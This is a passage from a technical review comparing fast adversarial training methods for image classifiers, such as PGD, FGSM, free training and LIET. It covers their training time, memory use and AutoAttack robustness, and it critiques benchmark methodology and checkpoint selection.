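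This range doesn't show whether ten steps were better than five. The search has no stated radius, and extra steps let the embeddings move further, so a fair test of step count would keep the radius constant, as the experiments on images do. Even an accurate search might not help if the embeddings it finds correspond to no real text.

### Which lessons carry over from images

The finite-difference algebra applies directly to weight perturbations, but the advice against reusing perturbations needs modifying because PATCHER's long attack on the weights remained useful for hundreds of updates.

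These experiments did not test whether one-step training on embeddings would suffer catastrophic overfitting. A follow-up could train models with one, two and ten steps at the same radius, then attack each with a much longer search. If the one-step model failed suddenly, random starts and added noise would be natural remedies.

It is also unclear whether defences like Booster mask gradients. Booster's weak results against long fine-tuning are consistent with a harmful loss that is flat at the released weights and steep nearby, but the penalty may instead have been too weak. Measuring ‖g₋‖ along the path of a simulated attack would help distinguish these explanations.

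## Training time, memory and robustness compared

Designers of fast training methods usually time them on their own hardware, against a baseline they chose. Finlay and Oberman's penalty took about half as long as PGD-7 training, and YOPO took less than a fifth as long as PGD-10 training. Because the baselines differ, these ratios do not establish that YOPO is faster.

### Why speed-ups do not carry over between papers

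Counting passes avoids some of these differences. By that count, PGD-k training should take k + 1 times as long as ordinary training, but measured ratios can be very different. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), a ResNet-50 epoch took 19.25 seconds with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with PGD-20 on the same graphics card, a ratio of about 6.4 rather than the predicted 21. The table compares that ratio with others.

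| Measurement | PGD steps | Expected ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Finlay and Oberman, ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 5.3–5.9 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues (YOPO), wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 11.6 |
| *Ignition Phase*, ResNet-50 | 20 | 21 | 6.4 |

The ratios are probably low because the graphics card is partly idle during ordinary training, for instance while images load, and the extra passes use some of that idle time. A fast method then saves less time than its pass count suggests. In the last row, even removing the search completely would make training only 6.4 times as fast.

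Absolute times also vary. PGD training of an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet took 230 minutes in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) and 476 minutes in the FastAT Benchmark. Differences in hardware, number of epochs or number of PGD steps could each explain a factor of two.

Papers also differ in what they time. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves out evaluation and the time spent reading and writing files. The compute table in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) leaves out adversarial evaluation and failed preliminary runs. Leaving out failed runs favours unstable methods, because their users have to repeat training more often.

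### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to remove most of these differences. They reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase and trained each with three random seeds. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet, where they report results for 20 of the methods. Every run lasted 100 epochs and used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation, with no outside data.

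The paper does not name the graphics card, the training radius or the number of PGD steps. Pan's later work quotes the results as accuracy at 8/255. PGD training took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training. Based on pass count, that would mean six PGD steps, but there could have been more if the timings include idle time.

The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results, with standard deviations across the three runs. NuAT and LIET are one-step methods. NuAT penalises changes in the model's outputs around each image, and LIET removes label information during training. FGSM-RS-CS is a random-start method designed to make training converge more smoothly.

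| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 1.95 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 2.01 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 1.39 |
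| Free adversarial training | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 1.40 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 1.30 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 1.39 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 | 1.39 |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 | 2.50 |

LIET took 37% as long as PGD with weight averaging and reached 99% of its robust accuracy. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, so they may have known its best settings better than those of rival methods. GradAlign, which penalises misaligned gradients, took almost three times as long as N-FGSM and was only 0.2 points more robust, less than the variation between runs.

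### Do fast methods surpass PGD training?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Their results support this conclusion for some choices of PGD baseline but not for others.

| Dataset | Fast methods above plain PGD | Fast methods above PGD with averaging | Best fast method | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 50.10% (NuAT) | 50.49% |
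| CIFAR-100 | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 26.64% (LIET) | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 11 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 19.88% (LIET) | 19.77% |

Most fast methods beat plain PGD, but only LIET beat PGD with weight averaging, and only on one dataset. Its lead there was 0.11 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty with three runs of each method.

Plain PGD is probably an unfair baseline. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but then the two PGD rows should be nearly identical, and they differ by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, plain PGD used 0.08–0.09 GB less memory than PGD with averaging, while FGSM and N-FGSM used the same amount as PGD with averaging. This suggests that the fast methods stored averaged weights and plain PGD did not. If so, much of the apparent advantage of one-step training over plain PGD comes from the averaging.

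PGD also came out ahead in a second comparison, in which Teymourian and colleagues ran many of the same methods in their own codebase, following the training setup of Wong and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, PGD-10 was more robust under AutoAttack than every one-step method on all four convolutional networks they tried, by 0.25 to 2.5 points. The next table compares their ResNet-18 results with the benchmark's.

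| Training | AutoAttack accuracy, Pan and Yao | AutoAttack accuracy, Teymourian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% (50.49% with averaging) | 46.46% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 43.96% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 42.49% |
| Free adversarial training | 44.34% | 42.10% |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 40.33 ± 0.13% |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 18.60 ± 19.21% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 14.15 ± 20.01% |
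| FGSM | 37.28% | 0.00% |

The two columns use the same dataset, network design and attack, but the methods rank differently. NuAT is the best fast method in one column and among the worst in the other, while ELLE is unstable in the first and stable in the second. The random-start figure in the second column is consistent with one run at about 42% and two at zero, so a single run could have shown either outcome.

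These differences do not mean that fast methods can never catch up, since Pan's later method with weight resets roughly matched averaged PGD.

### Larger images and memory

GradAlign loses its speed advantage over PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. FGSM-PGI, the prior-guided method, starts each attack from earlier perturbations.

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds | Peak memory (GB) | Time relative to FGSM | The same on CIFAR-10 |
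|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.87% | 8,109 | 4.56 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| N-FGSM | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.56 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FGSM-PGI | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.57 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| LIET | 19.88% | 11,463 | 4.61 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| ELLE | 18.81% | 19,270 | 8.85 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.56 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GradAlign | 17.87% | 35,944 | 6.76 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

GradAlign took 26% longer than PGD with averaging and was 1.9 points less robust. Its pass count would not have predicted the longer training time. Teymourian and colleagues list GradAlign at three forward and two backward passes per update, only one pass more than FGSM, but they note that such counts don't reflect batch size or the structure of the computation. GradAlign's count leaves out the extra work of double backpropagation. ELLE also adds just one forward pass, but that pass processes three points for every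 image.

PGD needs no more memory than FGSM, because it can discard the intermediate results of each step before taking the next. Fast methods therefore save time without saving memory, and some use far more memory than PGD. In single precision, storing one perturbation for every training image takes about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10, 4.9 GB for Tiny-ImageNet and 770 GB for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. The memory use of ATAS grows with the dataset, and Teymourian and colleagues could not run it on Tiny-ImageNet with their 24 GB graphics card.

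### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues proposed free adversarial training in 2019. It uses the fact that a backward pass can produce the weight gradient and the input gradient together. For a batch of images x and a perturbation δ, it works as follows:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass at x + δ to obtain both gradients.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Add ε·sign(input gradient) to δ and clip the result to the ball.
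4. Repeat these steps until the batch has had m updates, then use the final δ as the starting point for the next batch.

Each repetition takes two passes, the same as an ordinary update. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of updates the same, so training takes about as long as ordinary training. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 epochs.

The saving comes from using slightly outdated information. Each step of the attack uses a gradient from before the latest weight update, and each new batch starts with a perturbation made for different images. The steps are also coarse, since each has size ε and every pixel change therefore stays at −ε, 0 or ε.

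Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training slightly outperformed PGD-7 in about a seventh of the time. It did less well on ImageNet. At 4/255, a ResNet-50 reached 31.9% accuracy under PGD-50 after 3,016 minutes of free training and 36.4% after 10,435 minutes of PGD-2 training. PGD-2 also gave higher clean accuracy, at 64.1% compared with 60.2%. Shafahi and colleagues point out that free training of a larger ResNet-152 nearly closes the robustness gap. But the larger network takes about 2.4 times as long to train, which reduces the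 speed-up from 3.5-fold to about 1.4-fold.

Whether free training counts as "free" also depends on the baseline. Ordinary training took 13 hours in this experiment. Wong and colleagues objected that free training still needed more than ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, when ordinary training could finish in minutes for CIFAR-10 and hours for ImageNet.

In the FastAT Benchmark, free training took about as long as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy was 3.4 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet its robust accuracy was 13.51%, below even that of plain FGSM. Its advantage is stability. When Teymourian and colleagues tested it with four networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST, its average robust accuracy never collapsed. On PathMNIST it averaged 25.5–31.6% under AutoAttack, depending on the network, while N-FGSM averaged 1.9–19.0%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still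 uses free training.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Robust accuracy often peaks before the end of training, so the choice of checkpoint affects the result. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images. As a result, even plain FGSM scores well above zero, and the scores don't show whether a run later collapsed.

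The check also adds to training time. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images takes 21,000 image passes, and an epoch of FGSM training on the remaining 49,000 images takes 196,000. Running the check after every epoch would therefore add about 11% to the training time for FGSM, but only 2% for PGD-10.

Ye and colleagues instead picked the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. Their final scores are too optimistic because they come from the same images used to choose the checkpoint. They applied this rule to every method, which makes their internal comparison fairer, but comparing their numbers with results whose checkpoints were chosen on a held-out validation set is still risky.

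### PGD scores that overstate robustness

Ye and colleagues' method also shows how PGD can make the wrong change look like an improvement. At each update, the method combines gradients from clean images, adversarial images, and adversarial images with perturbed weights. A setting, R, limits how unequal the combination can be. The table gives results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | AutoAttack accuracy |
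|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

Raising R from 0.8 to 1.2 increased accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.7 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 1.3 points. Tuning R with PGD would select the setting with the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the three.

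The comparison of fast methods with PGD training also depends on the attack used to measure robustness. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, LIET leads PGD with weight averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. Kim, Lee and Lee's SSAT, which checks the loss at several points along the step, scores 51.46% under PGD-50 but only 38.33% under AutoAttack.

ELLE has the largest gap, at 14.7 points, probably because one run failed. If two of its three CIFAR-10 runs gave the same results and the third failed, the published means and standard deviations imply that the failed run scored about 47% under PGD-10, 37% under PGD-50 and 3% under AutoAttack. That pattern would indicate gradient masking, and a checkpoint rule based on PGD-10 would not have detected it.

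Even AutoAttack results can come from attacks of different strength. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses only two of AutoAttack's objectives and reports that the attacks are significantly stronger in 32-bit precision than in 16-bit.

### The cost of tuning

A method that needs several trial runs can lose its speed advantage. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 timings, PGD training with averaging takes as long as 3.6 runs of N-FGSM or 2.7 runs of LIET. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method needing a new search for each dataset should not count as fast, since the user could run PGD instead.

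The SORA paper tests six strengths of ELLE's penalty on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty gave the best accuracy under PGD-10, at 45.10%. On PathMNIST, the best penalty was 16 times as strong and reached 44.21%, but using that strength on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy to 40.70%. Tuning the penalty for each dataset requires trial runs, which add to ELLE's total training time. This argument favours SORA, which the paper ran with fixed settings, but it applies to any method whose best settings change between datasets. PGD also has settings to tune, so a complete comparison would include its trial runs too.

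### ImageNet and larger models

Early adversarial training on ImageNet could require a large cluster. Shafahi and colleagues cite a PGD-30 run from 2019 that used 128 graphics cards. Recent work trains larger models with much shorter searches:

- *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the web-scale dataset DataComp-1B. It uses PGD-2 for images 112 pixels wide, PGD-3 at 224 pixels and PGD-4 at 336.
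- *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) fine-tunes a 20-billion-parameter vision-language model for 9,000 updates on four H100 graphics cards, with PGD-2 and batches of 24 images.
- *Generalist++* (2025) reduces the search from ten steps to three for ImageNet.

Shorter searches can leave much of the ball unexplored. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, two steps of 2/255 move each pixel by at most 4/255 from its starting point, but the radius in one run was 12/255.

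Model size affects training time as much as the training method does. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, robust training of a medium-sized CLIP model on ImageNet took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU. A larger version took about six days on four, or 58 times as many GPU-hours. Generating the text captions with an 8-billion-parameter model took another ten days on two GPUs, so training time alone leaves out much of the computation.

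At this scale, the realistic alternatives to a surrogate are PGD-2 and PGD-3, which take six and eight passes per update. One-step training takes four, which is only a third fewer than PGD-2 but 82% fewer than PGD-10. The exact gradient penalty takes five.

PGD-2 is sometimes less robust than one-step training. On CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues found that one-step N-FGSM was 1.2 to 2.6 points more robust than PGD-2 under AutoAttack on all four convolutional networks, although PGD-2's clean accuracy was nearly five points higher. On PathMNIST, PGD-2 was far more robust on all four networks.

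There is less evidence for transformers, which make up most of the largest models. A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM did not collapse and reached 21.91% under AutoAttack, close to the 22.21% reached with PGD-2. On PathMNIST, the same kind of network reached 8.02% with FGSM, 25.74% with SORA and 43.09% with PGD-2. On ImageNet, the Swin-B transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues lost its robustness after 43 epochs of one-step training.
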